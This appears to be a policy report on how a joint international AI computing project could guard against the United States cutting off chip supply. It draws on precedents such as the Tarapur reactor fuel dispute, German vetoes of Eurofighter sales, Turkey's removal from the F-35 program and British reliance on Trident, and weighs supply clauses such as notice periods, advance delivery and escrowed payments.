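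On July 10, 2026, Commerce went further and let the UAE government, G42, its affiliate Core42 and a list of American companies receive AI chips in the UAE without licenses. In *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026), a former Commerce official said the change would end the administration's internal arguments over licenses for companies like G42. The UAE also joined a group of favored countries made up mostly of NATO members and other allies.

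This is the most generous arrangement Washington has made with a country it does not fully trust, but G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, or apply again. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* points out that their approval otherwise expires automatically, less than nine months after it began. A joint project could hardly accept such a condition, because it would no longer belong to its members if it became an American company.

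The other gap is that license-free status does not override the rules on end uses and end users in part 744 of the regulations, which include the provision Commerce used for its letter to Anthropic in June 2026. Commerce could therefore stop deliveries to an approved Emirati buyer with a letter, without removing the buyer from the approved list.

The bargain has worked so far because both sides still want something from it. In the July rule, Commerce cited the UAE's more than $1 trillion of investments in the United States and its help during the war with Iran. A joint project could match contributions in the same way. If it pays in installments as chips arrive, each side can stop when the other does. A partner that invests everything first has nothing left to withhold if the chips stop coming.

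Such a bargain can also depend too much on the people who made it. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the Emirati royal behind G42 had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company linked to President Trump, and cited reports that sensitive technology might leak to China. A later administration could see the arrangement as a favor and undo it.

### Standing permission for Korean factories in China

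Samsung and SK Hynix, two South Korean companies that make memory chips in China with American equipment, had a more formal promise. In 2023 the Commerce Department widened their validated end-user status, a standing permission that replaces separate licenses. The change effectively let SK Hynix bring in American equipment indefinitely, according to *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (Nam, 2026).

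The indefinite authorizations lasted a little over two years. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) removed three companies from the list, effective December 31, 2025. They were Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese subsidiaries and Intel's former plant in Dalian, which SK Hynix had agreed to buy for $9 billion in 2020. The notice contains no complaint about any of them. It states only that the responsible committee had decided to remove them and that Commerce could do so without prior notice or public comment.

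The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) gives the government's reason for the revocation. Officials considered the privilege unfair to American companies because no American-owned factory in China had it. A buyer cannot prevent this kind of revocation, because it does not depend on the buyer's conduct.

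The companies did get 120 days' notice and a partial replacement. Commerce said it intended to grant licenses to keep the existing factories running, but not to expand them or upgrade their technology. Suppliers now need yearly licenses, which limit quantities. SK Hynix received one for 2026, but in early November 2026 it was still negotiating the one for 2027.

The two sides also disagree about what counts as expansion. SK Hynix wants to install equipment in an empty cleanroom it has already built at Dalian, and argues that this differs from building a new factory. American officials apparently see it as new capacity. Executives of Solidigm, SK Hynix's American subsidiary, met Commerce officials nearly ten times between late August and early November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). Commerce neither granted the license nor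 formally refused it.

Samsung and SK Hynix have responded by increasing equipment purchases for their Chinese plants through 2027, even as future access to Western tools becomes less predictable (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades*). They may want to install the tools while they can still get them.

Commerce has since narrowed another standing arrangement because of what other companies did. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports that the November 2026 rule sharply cut back a fast track for approved chip packaging and testing companies. Korean manufacturers had used it to handle orders from designers in third countries. The rule was meant to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies in those countries, but the Korean companies lost the convenience too.

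### The 30-year promise to Tarapur

A treaty should be the strongest guarantee of supply, and India had one. In October 1963 the United States agreed to supply enriched uranium until 1993 for two reactors at Tarapur, north of Mumbai, and India accepted international inspections of the plant in return. General Electric built the reactors, which began commercial operation in 1969. Singh's *Fact file of US nuclear policy in South Asia* reports that a 1966 contract also forbade India to buy the fuel from anyone else, so the guarantee increased India's dependence on its supplier.

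In May 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a different reactor, which Canada had supplied and which ran with American heavy water. Congress responded with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of March 1978. The law barred nuclear exports to any country it classed as having no nuclear weapons, unless that country opened all its nuclear facilities to international inspection. India refused. Congress allowed about two years for the change but made no permanent exception for existing agreements, so the law overrode the 1963 promise.

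Deliveries had already become unreliable. In January 1978 President Jimmy Carter promised the Indian parliament in person that the fuel would come. In March the Indian government told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, that a shipment was late because the U.S. Congress was still considering the bill. Carter tried to keep his promise, and twice authorized shipments after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the independent agency that licenses nuclear exports, had failed to approve them.

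The second attempt, in 1980, almost failed, even though the partner had a treaty, a contract and the president's support. The commission and the State Department each gave the U.S. Senate a legal analysis of how the new law applied to the fuel shipments. The House of Representatives voted to block them, and the Senate fell two votes short of doing the same.

The two governments settled the dispute in July 1982 by agreeing that France would take over. In October, members of India's upper house asked whether France had added conditions to those of 1963, according to the Rajya Sabha's *Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant* (1982). American supply ended ten years early. France replaced the United States in 1983, according to IDSA's *The Franco-Indian Quest for an Independent Nuclear Policy, 1950–1974*.

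Washington had a strong reason to find a replacement. India argued that if the United States broke its side of the agreement, India would no longer have to accept inspections at Tarapur or ask permission to extract plutonium from the used fuel. The agreement could not force Congress to allow exports, but a default would put those controls at risk.

India had more difficulty with spare parts than with fuel. France could make fuel to the right specification, but it had not designed the reactors. Business India (1993) blames an American embargo on spares for a reduction in each reactor's capacity from 210 to 160 megawatts. The immediate cause was leaking steam generators. According to an article in the archive of Rohini Nilekani Philanthropies, Secretary of State George Shultz later assured India that the United States would supply parts.

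France also stopped supplying the fuel when its own arrangement ended in October 1993. Some Indian officials took this as pressure to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993). China and then Russia supplied the plant afterwards.

US courts treat a later act of Congress as overriding an earlier treaty, so an American promise of supply holds only until Congress passes a law against it. The United States may still be in breach of international law, but a court ruling to that effect would not restore the supply of uranium or chips.

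### What India asked for the second time

When India negotiated a new nuclear agreement with the United States, it planned for the possibility that promises of supply might not be kept. In December 2006 Congress passed a law permitting an agreement, and in July 2007 the two governments announced a text, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. The agreement took effect in 2008.

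Under Article 5, the United States would help India build a strategic reserve of fuel large enough to guard against interruptions over the lifetime of its reactors. It would also help India negotiate a supply arrangement with the International Atomic Energy Agency. If deliveries stopped anyway, the two governments would convene a group of friendly suppliers, such as Russia, France and Britain, to restore them. Elsewhere in the agreement, a party must normally give a year's notice before withdrawing. If it demands its equipment or fuel back, it must pay their market value.

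These assurances are weaker than they look. When President George W. Bush sent the agreement to Congress in September 2008, he described its fuel promises as political commitments that the agreement did not make legally binding. The 2006 law also limited any fuel reserve to what reactors would reasonably need to operate. It made it US policy to try to stop other countries from supplying India if American exports ended under that law, which could conflict with the executive branch's promise to look for replacement suppliers in a crisis.

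Nobody has had to find out which would prevail. In February 2025, more than 16 years after the agreement, the two countries were still planning to build American-designed reactors in India, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in India*. India gained more from a related decision in September 2008, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member countries coordinate controls on nuclear exports, lifted its restrictions on trade with India. India could then buy uranium from Russia, Kazakhstan, Canada and others, so it no longer had to rely on any one government's promise.

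An AI project could copy the reserve and the notice period, but the group of friendly suppliers would be nearly useless, because no other allied country has a comparable accelerator to offer.

### Clauses that a project could write

A later law can override almost any promise of continued supply, so a project should prefer clauses that take effect before a cut-off, or that someone outside the United States can carry out afterwards.

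| Clause | Who must act after a cut-off | Does it survive a change in US law? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice period | US government | No |
| Delivery in advance | Nobody | Yes |
| Maintenance exemption | US government and the maker | No |
| Software and manuals held by the project | The project | Mostly |
| Software and manuals held by a third party | The third party | Probably not |
| Compensation from money already set aside abroad | The account's manager | Mostly |
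| Release from the members' own obligations | The members | Yes |

A notice period may be the easiest clause to obtain. The government can revoke a license without notice, but it has often allowed some time. Samsung and SK Hynix had 120 days, and Huawei's chipmakers had the same time to finish orders in 2020, but Anthropic reportedly had ninety minutes. A project that receives 100,000 chips a year would get about 33,000 chips, worth roughly $1.3 billion, in 120 days of normal deliveries. Officials would worry that a suspect buyer would use the time to hoard chips, as Huawei did, but they might accept a clause that lets deliveries continue at the usual rate and forbids the buyer to speed them up.

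Delivery in advance gives firmer protection because it leaves nothing for the supplier to do later. The contract should require the chipmaker to ship spare parts with the first chips, rather than when something breaks, and give the project ownership on arrival. The members could also tie their own spending to deliveries, for example by approving each new building only when most of its chips are in the country. They would then avoid Iran's experience of owning a plant without a reactor. American law would still restrict what the project could do with the chips, including reselling them or moving them abroad.

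The best model for a maintenance exemption is the temporary general license that Commerce issued on May 20, 2019, days after it put Huawei on the Entity List. Companies could keep supporting Huawei networks and phones already in use, including with software updates, but could not supply parts for new products. The license also let security researchers tell Huawei about flaws. Commerce said it wanted to give telephone companies that relied on Huawei equipment, some of them small companies in rural America, time to make other arrangements.

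The license first ran for 90 days. Commerce extended it five times, twice by only about six weeks, before letting it lapse on August 13, 2020, except for a narrow permission for security research on existing networks. The exemption lasted almost 15 months, but nobody relying on it could plan more than a few months ahead. Commerce might be less patient with a joint project, because the project would probably have few American users to lobby for an extension.

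The project's clause should run for the life of the cluster and define maintenance carefully, as the dispute over the Dalian cleanroom shows. Makers stop producing old accelerators after a few years, so a technician may have to replace a dead chip with a faster one, which an official could call an upgrade. The clause could avoid the argument by capping the cluster's total computing power and letting the project install any part that keeps it below the cap.

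Such a clause would not bind Congress, and the Commerce Department could withdraw it by rule. But the supplying government would concede relatively little, since the clause gives the project no capacity beyond what that government has already approved. Security updates should be even easier to agree on, because the United States would also suffer if Chinese spies stole a model from an unpatched cluster in Europe.

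Software companies often place source code with a neutral third party, who releases it to customers if the company goes bankrupt. A project could ask Nvidia to deposit its firmware code, repair manuals and diagnostic tools in the same way. However, a new American restriction could block the release. Sending the files abroad from the United States is an export, and even if the third party is in Switzerland, handing them to the project is still a transfer under American rules. Encrypting the files and releasing only the key does not help, because the rules treat the key much as they treat the files it unlocks.

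The project should therefore receive its copies at the start, under whatever license they need, and promise in the contract not to open them unless supply stops. Then nobody has to deliver anything during the crisis. A new rule could still restrict how the project used the files, but it would be difficult to enforce inside a member's own data center.

Source code alone would not let engineers repair the firmware, because the chips accept only versions that Nvidia has signed. Nvidia would be right to refuse to deposit its signing key, since a thief could use it to attack the same chips everywhere. It would be safer to make the project's chips accept a second key that works on no other chips. Nvidia would have to build this in before delivery, and a small customer is unlikely to persuade it to do so.

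Compensation is difficult to obtain because sellers' contracts usually excuse them when a government forbids delivery. The project would need a clause requiring Nvidia to pay even if an export restriction blocks delivery. Nvidia would charge for taking on that risk, as it should, because it does not control the government's decision.

A promise of payment from the US government would put the cost on the party that decides whether supply continues. *United States v. Winstar* (1996) provides some precedent for enforcing such a promise. American regulators had promised favorable accounting rules to banks that took over failing savings institutions in the 1980s, and Congress ended those rules in 1989. The Supreme Court held that Congress could change the law but the government had to pay damages for breaking its contracts. However, federal agencies generally cannot promise open-ended payments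 for which Congress has provided no money, so Congress would probably have to approve the guarantee first.

A simpler method is to hold back part of the price. The project could pay 10% of a $4 billion order into an account in a neutral country, and the maker would collect it after three years of uninterrupted support. If support stopped, the project would keep the $400 million, about the cost of 10,000 accelerators. The money could not buy Nvidia chips after a cut-off, but it could pay for repairs, engineers or the move to another supplier.

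The Tarapur case suggests a clause that costs nothing up front. In return for chips, a joint project will probably owe the United States duties such as investment, inspections, security rules and limits on Chinese equipment. The agreement could suspend those duties if supply stops without a breach by the project. The members would carry out this clause themselves, so Congress could not repeal it. Suspending every duty would be dangerous, because a project that stopped guarding its models would endanger its own members. Investment and purchasing commitments would be safer to suspend.

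### The case for keeping the power to revoke

A supplying government has good reasons to refuse most of these clauses. It cannot switch off chips it has already shipped, so control over the next delivery is its main leverage if a partner breaks the rules. An unconditional guarantee would protect a careless or dishonest partner as well as a good one.

Canada had supplied India with a reactor on the condition of peaceful use, and India described its 1974 nuclear test as peaceful. Canada and the United States had not foreseen this interpretation when they made their promises. Suppliers of AI chips face similar uncertainty, since a cluster that a government approves for ordinary research may, two years later, be able to train a model that finds dangerous flaws in software. Woodward and Rogoyski favor guarantees for allies, but accept that the capabilities allied defenders need are among those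 that justify restrictions.

A joint project adds further risks. A thief needs to breach only the least secure member. A friendly government may lose an election to a party with closer ties to Beijing or Moscow. A company with a share in the project may have Chinese customers, which was part of the objection to licenses for G42. Given these risks, no responsible government would promise to keep shipping chips whatever happened.

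This is a strong case for control over new chips, and a weaker one for control over repairs and security updates, which add no capacity. It does not support revoking a license for unrelated reasons. Inspectors can investigate smuggling, theft and forbidden military use. A tariff dispute creates no security risk in the cluster, yet Commerce can revoke a license for any foreign policy interest. A project might therefore leave the power to revoke licenses in place but limit the reasons for using it. Woodward and Rogoyski propose standing assurances along these lines, with published criteria for restrictions, prior consultation, remedies and exceptions for allies.

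### Would partners build their own chips?

Partners can reply that a supplier who keeps every option open will eventually lose its customers. The usual example is Galileo, Europe's alternative to GPS. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude from this example that promises of continued supply are "never fully credible". They think the problem is worse for AI, because the technology belongs to private companies that also have duties to shareholders and creditors.

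In 1996 President Bill Clinton announced that the United States would stop degrading the civilian GPS signal within ten years, and it did so in May 2000. European governments went on with Galileo, their own satellite navigation system, anyway. In December 2001 the US deputy secretary of defense, Paul Wolfowitz, wrote to European defense ministers to object, and in March 2002 the EU's transport ministers released money to develop the system. In 2007 the United States announced that its next generation of satellites would be unable to degrade the signal. This was a far better guarantee than a promise, since a later president could not simply reverse it, but Europe had already been committed to Galileo for five years.

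Besides fearing the loss of access to GPS, European governments wanted work for their space companies, a share of the market for receivers and better coverage in northern Europe. Galileo opened its first services only in December 2016, almost 15 years after the ministers' decision. People kept using GPS in the meantime, and most new phones now use both systems.

American officials could conclude that being an unreliable supplier does them little harm. Europe would need many years to develop a competitive accelerator and would still rely on American design software. Officials who approve a shipment that ends up in China will face a hearing in Congress, but nobody will blame them if a European chip company takes some of Nvidia's sales in 2040. The threat to build alternatives is therefore more likely to influence Nvidia, which would lose the sales, than the officials who decide on licenses.

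China's response to American export controls strengthens the argument. Huawei had little reason to make its accelerators the center of Chinese AI while its customers could freely buy Nvidia's best chips, but it now supplies DeepSeek. If allies came to see American chips as equally unreliable, they would have a reason to fund replacements that look wasteful today, and some might decide to buy from Huawei despite the political trouble.

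### Counter-leverage from suppliers of equipment

Some likely members of a joint project can retaliate if their supply is cut off, because chipmakers need Dutch and Japanese equipment and South Korean memory. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest using this leverage to obtain enforceable guarantees and fallback purchase rights.

A threat to halt supplies of equipment or memory is hard to carry out, because the halt would also reduce the project's own supply of chips. The threat is most useful before a deal, when governments can trade access to equipment for terms on chips, and least useful as a response to a single delayed license.

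SK Hynix recently tried a milder form of pressure. Its subsidiary Solidigm planned to spend about $45 billion on two memory factories in Marcy, New York, on the condition that it got permission to equip the Dalian plant. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick seemed excited about the investment when the company's executives visited in August 2026. But Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler still opposed sending more American tools to China to expand or upgrade production, and Solidigm did not get the license. On December 4, two people familiar with the matter said Solidigm had dropped the New York plan, according to Reuters' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026).

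One of them added that a weaker market for this type of memory had contributed to the decision, so the company may have wanted the project less by the time it gave it up. The request was also for equipment at a factory in China, which is harder for Washington to approve than chips for a cluster in Finland. Even so, the administration let the project be dropped rather than approve the equipment, although it had pressed SK Hynix to build more in the United States.

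## How have joint weapons programs handled dependence on one member's licenses and parts?

Members of a joint weapons program help to pay for the weapon and often build part of it, but this has protected some members' access much better than others'. Germany held up its partners' sales of a jointly built fighter to Saudi Arabia for more than five years. The United States removed Turkey from the F-35 fighter program and found other companies to make its parts. Britain has relied on the United States to maintain its Trident missiles since the 1990s, and that arrangement has held.

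### The Debré–Schmidt agreement

France and West Germany developed several weapons together in the 1960s and 1970s, including the Milan anti-tank missile and the Alpha Jet trainer. France wanted to export them widely, which would spread development costs, but West Germany had stricter rules on where its arms could go. Since each country made parts the other needed, either could stop a sale by refusing an export license for its own parts.

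In December 1971 and February 1972, France and West Germany signed an agreement reached by their defense ministers, Michel Debré and Helmut Schmidt. According to Géhin and Quéau's *L'ombre d'un doute* (2021), neither country could oppose the other's exports of joint weapons, except in exceptional circumstances. The text was still secret in 2018, but according to the Bundestag's *Das Schmidt-Debré-Abkommen*, its content was known because the German defense ministry had described it in letters to arms companies.

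The agreement worked for a long time. In the 1980s France sold Franco-German missiles to Iraq, a country that Germany itself would hardly have supplied. Under the arrangement, Germany gave up control over where its parts ended up, but secrecy helped its government avoid some of the public argument.

The agreement covered only seven joint projects and did not define when a refusal was justified, and both weaknesses mattered more over time. Géhin and Quéau report that in 2012 and 2014 Germany blocked sales of French armored vehicles to Saudi Arabia and another country by stopping German subcontractors from delivering parts. These were French vehicles with some German components, so an agreement about joint weapons was probably little help. The French Senate's *Make international cooperation smoother* complains that a single German engine gasket or switch gave Germany a legal veto over an otherwise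 mostly French product. Some license applications took more than a year, and companies paid heavy late fees or lost the contract.

### Germany and the Saudi Eurofighters

Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain jointly build the Eurofighter Typhoon jet. In March 2018 Saudi Arabia, which already had 72 Typhoons, signed a preliminary agreement with Britain for 48 more. After Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi that October, Germany stopped approving arms exports to Saudi Arabia, and in November it also halted deliveries it had already licensed.

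Britain had made no such decision, but it could not build the jets without German parts. In February 2019 its foreign secretary, Jeremy Hunt, wrote to the German foreign minister that he was very concerned about the effect of Germany's decision on British and European industry. The French press reported the same month that Germany was also blocking the Meteor, a European air-to-air missile that the Saudi jets would carry. Its motor comes from a company in Bavaria. France's economy minister, Bruno Le Maire, said that joint weapons programs with Germany made no sense if the partners could not export the results.

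The halt hurt companies that had no part in the dispute. Géhin and Quéau describe Nicolas Industrie, a small French company that was making heavy towing vehicles for a German contractor's Saudi order. When Germany blocked the export, the company lost half its jobs, and its German main shareholder moved the remaining work to Germany.

Germany relaxed the halt in stages. In March 2019 it let its companies keep supplying parts to joint programs for a limited time, while pressing its partners not to deliver finished weapons to Saudi Arabia. In 2022 it approved about €36 million of equipment and ammunition for the jets Saudi Arabia already had. In January 2024 the foreign minister, Annalena Baerbock, said Germany would no longer oppose the sale of new Eurofighters. The partners had complained since 2019, but Germany dropped its opposition only after its view of Saudi Arabia changed, partly because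 Saudi forces had shot down missiles that the Houthi movement in Yemen had fired at Israel.

The veto remained in place, and Germany also held up a sale of Eurofighters to Turkey until July 2025. Three months later, Britain signed a contract for 20 jets, worth about £8 billion.

Four governments owned the Eurofighter program, and each had a strong interest in exports, but one of them could stop a sale for everyone because nobody else made the parts it supplied. Washington could likewise stop a joint AI project that used American chips from selling computing time to a country it distrusted, or from moving part of its cluster there.

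### The 20% rule

France and Germany replaced the Debré–Schmidt agreement on October 23, 2019, and signed a similar treaty with Spain in September 2021. That treaty took effect in June 2022, and Britain joined it in December 2025, according to *Agreement on Defence Export Controls*, a Dutch government record on Overheid.nl. Italy, the fourth Eurofighter country, is not a party to it.

The treaty's text, in the UK government's *Agreement on Defence Export Controls* (2025), treats exports differently depending on how the partners made the product.

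| Product | What a partner government must do |
|---|---|
| Weapon from a joint government program | Allow the export, or object within two months and negotiate |
| Product of an industrial partnership that the governments have recognized | The same |
| Another partner's product in which its own companies' parts are below 20% of the value | License the parts without delay |
| Product containing its missiles, guns, ammunition, tank turrets or combat aircraft engines | No automatic approval for these parts |

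In the first three cases, a government can still refuse if it decides that the export would harm its "direct interests or its national security". A government that objects to an export from a joint program must try to propose an alternative.

The 20% threshold settles the dispute over minor parts such as gaskets and switches. The company that assembles the weapon calculates each country's share of the parts by value and certifies it to its suppliers, who can then get their licenses without a new political decision about the final buyer. Géhin and Quéau expect arguments over the calculation, since a government that doubts the certificate can ask for a breakdown of prices. They also point out that the rule excludes missiles, the kind of product that caused trouble in 2019.

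Spare parts caused a dispute almost at once. According to the French Senate, the two governments had agreed that the 2019 rule would cover spares for weapons France had already sold, but Germany then decided that it applied only to future contracts. Germany later exempted a large share of the licences concerned. The current treaty is clearer. If a part is exported under the 20% rule, its maintenance, repairs and spares get the same simple treatment as the part itself.

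That last provision would be worth copying for chips. If the supplying member has approved a cluster, a replacement board should need no new judgment about the cluster's owner or purpose. The two-month limit would help too, because a government would have to state its objection within that time. The Siemens switchgear for Akkuyu was delayed far longer than that, though no one refused it.

The threshold would be much less useful for an AI cluster. Accelerators make up most of a cluster's price, so American parts would exceed 20% of the value in almost any cluster the project could build. The rule would stop a country that supplied only pumps or cables from holding up the others, but it would not stop the main supplier. The members also could not rely on the existing treaty. According to the UK government's *Guidance on Agreement on Defence Export Controls* (2026), it covers only items on the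 EU's list of military goods, and most AI chips are commercial products.

It is unclear how much the treaty restrains governments. Britain says it will still judge each application by its own criteria, and that the treaty creates an "expectation" of favorable treatment (UK government (2025)). A government can leave with six months' notice, but it must still follow the treaty's rules for applications that companies made before its departure took effect. Even so, the treaty offers more protection than an American is-informed letter does.

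Germany's reputation has also hurt it. The French Senate reports that some French manufacturers began designing "German-free" weapons. A 2019 paper from Germany's own security policy academy, BAKS, gives the same warning. Chip buyers cannot react so quickly, because a French company can find another gasket supplier far more easily than an alternative to Nvidia.

### Japan's decision before the fighter exists

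Britain, Italy and Japan are developing a fighter that they hope to have in service by 2035. Exports were a problem from the start, because Britain and Italy wanted foreign orders to reduce the price of each aircraft, while Japan had for decades allowed almost no sales of lethal weapons. Japan's share of the parts would have let it veto any foreign order.

In March 2024 the Japanese cabinet agreed to allow exports of the future fighter, but only to countries that had signed a defense equipment agreement with Japan (15 at the time) and where no fighting was under way. The cabinet must also approve each sale. Under the treaty that set up the program's joint agency, each of the three governments applies its own export laws.

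Japan therefore kept its veto, but about 11 years before the first delivery it told its partners which buyers it might accept. They can plan their sales around that list, whereas Britain had already made a preliminary deal with Saudi Arabia when Germany changed its mind. Japan has not yet applied the rule to an actual sale. A similar rule would suit chips well. The United States could approve a list of countries and sites for a project's clusters before the members pay for the buildings, so the members would learn early if Washington objected to a location.

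### Replacing Turkey's 1,005 parts

Belfield would copy the F-35 program for AI. The F-35 is an American fighter that eight partner countries originally helped pay for and build. In July 2019 the US Department of Defense removed one of them, Turkey, from the program because it had bought the S-400, a Russian air defense system whose radar might have gathered information about the F-35.

Turkish companies made 1,005 of the aircraft's parts. Some already had a second maker, such as the center section of the fuselage, which Northrop Grumman also built in California. Others, including the large cockpit display, came only from Turkey.

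The US government had to find new suppliers for all the F-35 parts made in Turkey without stopping production. The Defense Department told the program to stop placing orders in Turkey in March 2020, but let it accept deliveries on existing contracts until about 2022. An American official told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, that this would help avoid disruption and extra cost, according to BloombergQuint's *F-35 Part Shortage Grows as GAO Flags Risk of Turkey’s Exit*.

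The F-35 program quickly identified replacements for its Turkish suppliers, by the end of 2019, but those companies still had to set up production and pass tests. Defense Mirror's *Turkey's F-35 Program Ouster* reports that the aircraft's builder expected this to take over a year. In May 2020, auditors found that production of 15 key parts was still too slow (Breaking Defense (2020)). By December 2020 the new suppliers had qualified for 95% of the airframe parts and 76% of the engine parts, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2021).

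The change does not seem to have delayed the aircraft much. Of the 94 jets delivered by November 2020, 65 were late, but officials blamed the pandemic, parts shortages, the wrong fasteners and cracks in a fuel tank safety system. Turkey's departure probably made the shortages somewhat worse.

The program estimated that setting up the new suppliers would cost $108 million, or about $107,000 per part. It had not yet negotiated prices with them, so the real cost may have been higher. In July 2019 Ellen Lord, the Pentagon official in charge of buying weapons, had estimated the cost at $500 million to $600 million. Even $600 million is only about 0.14% of the $428 billion the program expected to spend on buying the aircraft.

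Turkey lost far more. It says it paid $1.4 billion, but it received no jets it could take home. The US Air Force bought eight jets that Lockheed Martin, the main contractor, had built for Turkey. Lord expected Turkish companies to lose about $9 billion of work over the life of the program.

Making parts for a joint program does little to protect a member that the leader wants to remove. The F-35 program could replace Turkey as a supplier because it controlled the design. Another company could work from the same drawings and, after passing the tests, deliver a part that fitted the same aircraft. A joint AI project led by the United States could replace a member's cooling equipment, server frames or power supplies in much the same way, but not ASML's lithography machines.

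The same method would fail if the project lost Nvidia as a supplier, because the members do not own Nvidia's chip designs. A project could insist on owning the designs of its boards, racks and cooling system, so that any competent manufacturer could supply them. This would be cheap to arrange at the start, but the project would still be just as dependent on Nvidia for the chips, which are the most expensive part.

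Of these practices, a joint AI project should most want a long handover. After expelling Turkey, the F-35 program kept buying from Turkish companies for about three years because it needed their parts. The United States gave Turkey no comparable period for the jets. It could give Turkish suppliers more time because doing so helped its own production, and a joint AI project would need to give Washington a similar reason to keep deliveries going.

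### Does the F-35 have a kill switch?

In March 2025 the United States suspended military aid to Ukraine and stopped sharing some intelligence with it. European politicians then asked whether Washington could also disable the F-35s their countries had bought. Some suspected a "kill switch", a hidden way to turn the aircraft off remotely. The Pentagon's F-35 office and the head of Belgium's armed forces both denied that one existed.

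Nobody has published evidence of a kill switch, but the owners cannot rule one out by inspecting the software themselves because the United States decided in 2009 not to give any partner the full source code. The debate also drew attention away from well-documented forms of dependence that would cause most of the same damage over time.

F-35 squadrons depend on a computer system to manage maintenance and supply. For years this was the Autonomic Logistics Information System, or ALIS. According to GAO, squadrons use it to order parts, plan missions and keep track of repairs and training. ALIS worked badly even for the US military, which began replacing it in 2020. A squadron can fly without a connection for a while, but it soon has trouble keeping records and ordering parts.

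The F-35 also needs mission data files, which help its computer recognize an enemy's radars and missiles. The files go out of date as the enemy changes its equipment. Several partners have their own staff to prepare them, but the laboratories are at an American air base in Florida. An F-35 with old files would still fly, though its pilot would be in more danger.

Israel negotiated better terms, which let it install some of its own electronics and software and do more of its own heavy maintenance than other foreign owners. It obtained these rights as part of the purchase, while it still had bargaining power, and it has had to pay for its own engineering and testing. The equivalent for an AI project would be the right to sign firmware for its own chips. Israel's case suggests a supplier can grant such a right to a close ally, but Israel is an unusually favored customer.

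In February 2026 the Dutch state secretary for defense, Gijs Tuinman, suggested that an owner could "jailbreak" an F-35 like an iPhone, bypassing the maker's controls on the software. He did not explain how. A government that did this would have to maintain the altered software alone and would still need parts.

### One stock of spares for everyone

F-35 owners draw spare parts from a common stock, and the United States owns each part until someone installs it in an aircraft. This is cheaper than having each country buy its own reserve, and a small air force can get a rare part without stocking one itself.

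The common stock also makes it difficult for a minor supplier to cut off a single country. In September 2024 Britain suspended about 30 licenses for arms exports to Israel because of the war in Gaza, but it exempted F-35 parts that went into the common stock. Ministers argued that they could not keep British parts from reaching Israel without disrupting the whole international fleet. In June 2025 the High Court in London rejected a legal challenge to the exemption. A Dutch appeals court, by contrast, had ordered the Netherlands in February 2024 to stop sending F-35 parts to Israel from a Dutch warehouse, but Israel's F-35s kept flying.

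The United States, by contrast, manages the stock and can decide which country receives a part. If the supplying member ran a shared reserve of accelerators, it could do the same. If the project's members owned the reserve together and kept it on their own territory, no member could easily deny parts to another, though an American rule could still restrict shipments between them.

Sharing parts creates an administrative burden that would be serious for chips. GAO's *F-35 Program* found that one contractor had lost over a million spare parts, worth more than $85 million, since May 2018. The program office had reviewed less than 2% of those losses and did not keep complete records. Losing accelerators on anything like that scale would look like smuggling, so a shared reserve of chips would need a serial number for every item and regular counts from the first day.

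### Britain's Trident missiles

Britain builds its own nuclear submarines and warheads but uses American missiles. Under the Polaris Sales Agreement of 1963, which the two governments extended to Trident in the early 1980s, Britain bought the right to 58 Trident missiles. It does not own particular missiles but draws them from a stock shared with the US Navy. British submarines collect them at Kings Bay, an American naval base in Georgia, and the missiles go back there for major maintenance. Technicians fit the British warheads in Scotland.

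Britain chose this dependence to save money. It had planned to service Trident in Scotland, but in 1982 the government decided to use the American base, expecting to save several hundred million pounds. Britain also paid only a fixed $116 million toward the missile's development. France did not want such dependence and pays for its own submarine-launched missiles.

The British government says it needs no American permission to fire its Trident missiles, and the missiles navigate by their own instruments and the stars, without GPS. Britain therefore controls the use of the weapon but depends on the United States to keep it working. In 2014 the Trident Commission, an independent inquiry led by three former British ministers and party leaders, concluded that if the United States withdrew its cooperation completely, the British capability would probably last for months rather than years. This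 was an experienced judgment rather than a published calculation. The commission still recommended keeping Trident because it thought a complete withdrawal very unlikely.

An AI cluster would keep working for years rather than months after losing support. Britain has only four missile submarines and keeps one at sea at all times, so it has little room for failures. But a working Trident missile is still useful after 20 years, so Britain depends on its supplier mainly for maintenance, whereas an AI project would depend on its supplier mainly for new hardware.

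Cooperation between Britain and the United States was much less steady in its early years than it has been since 1963. The two countries had worked together on the atomic bomb during the Second World War, and in 1943 their leaders secretly agreed to cooperate. In 1946 Congress, most of whose members did not know about the agreement, passed a law that ended most of this cooperation. Secrecy had made it easier for Germany to keep its promise to France, but here it meant that American legislators had no reason to respect the promise to Britain. Britain continued alone and tested its own bomb in 1952.

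Britain later canceled its own long-range missile and planned to rely on Skybolt, an American missile for bombers. The United States canceled Skybolt in late 1962 after failed tests and rising costs. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan persuaded President John F. Kennedy to sell Britain the Polaris submarine missile instead, and the two reached a deal within weeks. Although Britain was a close ally with direct access to the president, its first submarine with Polaris did not go on patrol until 1968, more than five years after the deal.

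Cooperation has continued since then under governments of every party, through several serious disagreements. The United States gains an ally whose nuclear forces support NATO, and Britain helps pay for a system that the US Navy needs anyway. A joint AI project could benefit from a similar overlap by using the same chips and support contracts as US government laboratories. American officials would then have their own reasons to keep parts and expertise available, although they could still refuse to share them.

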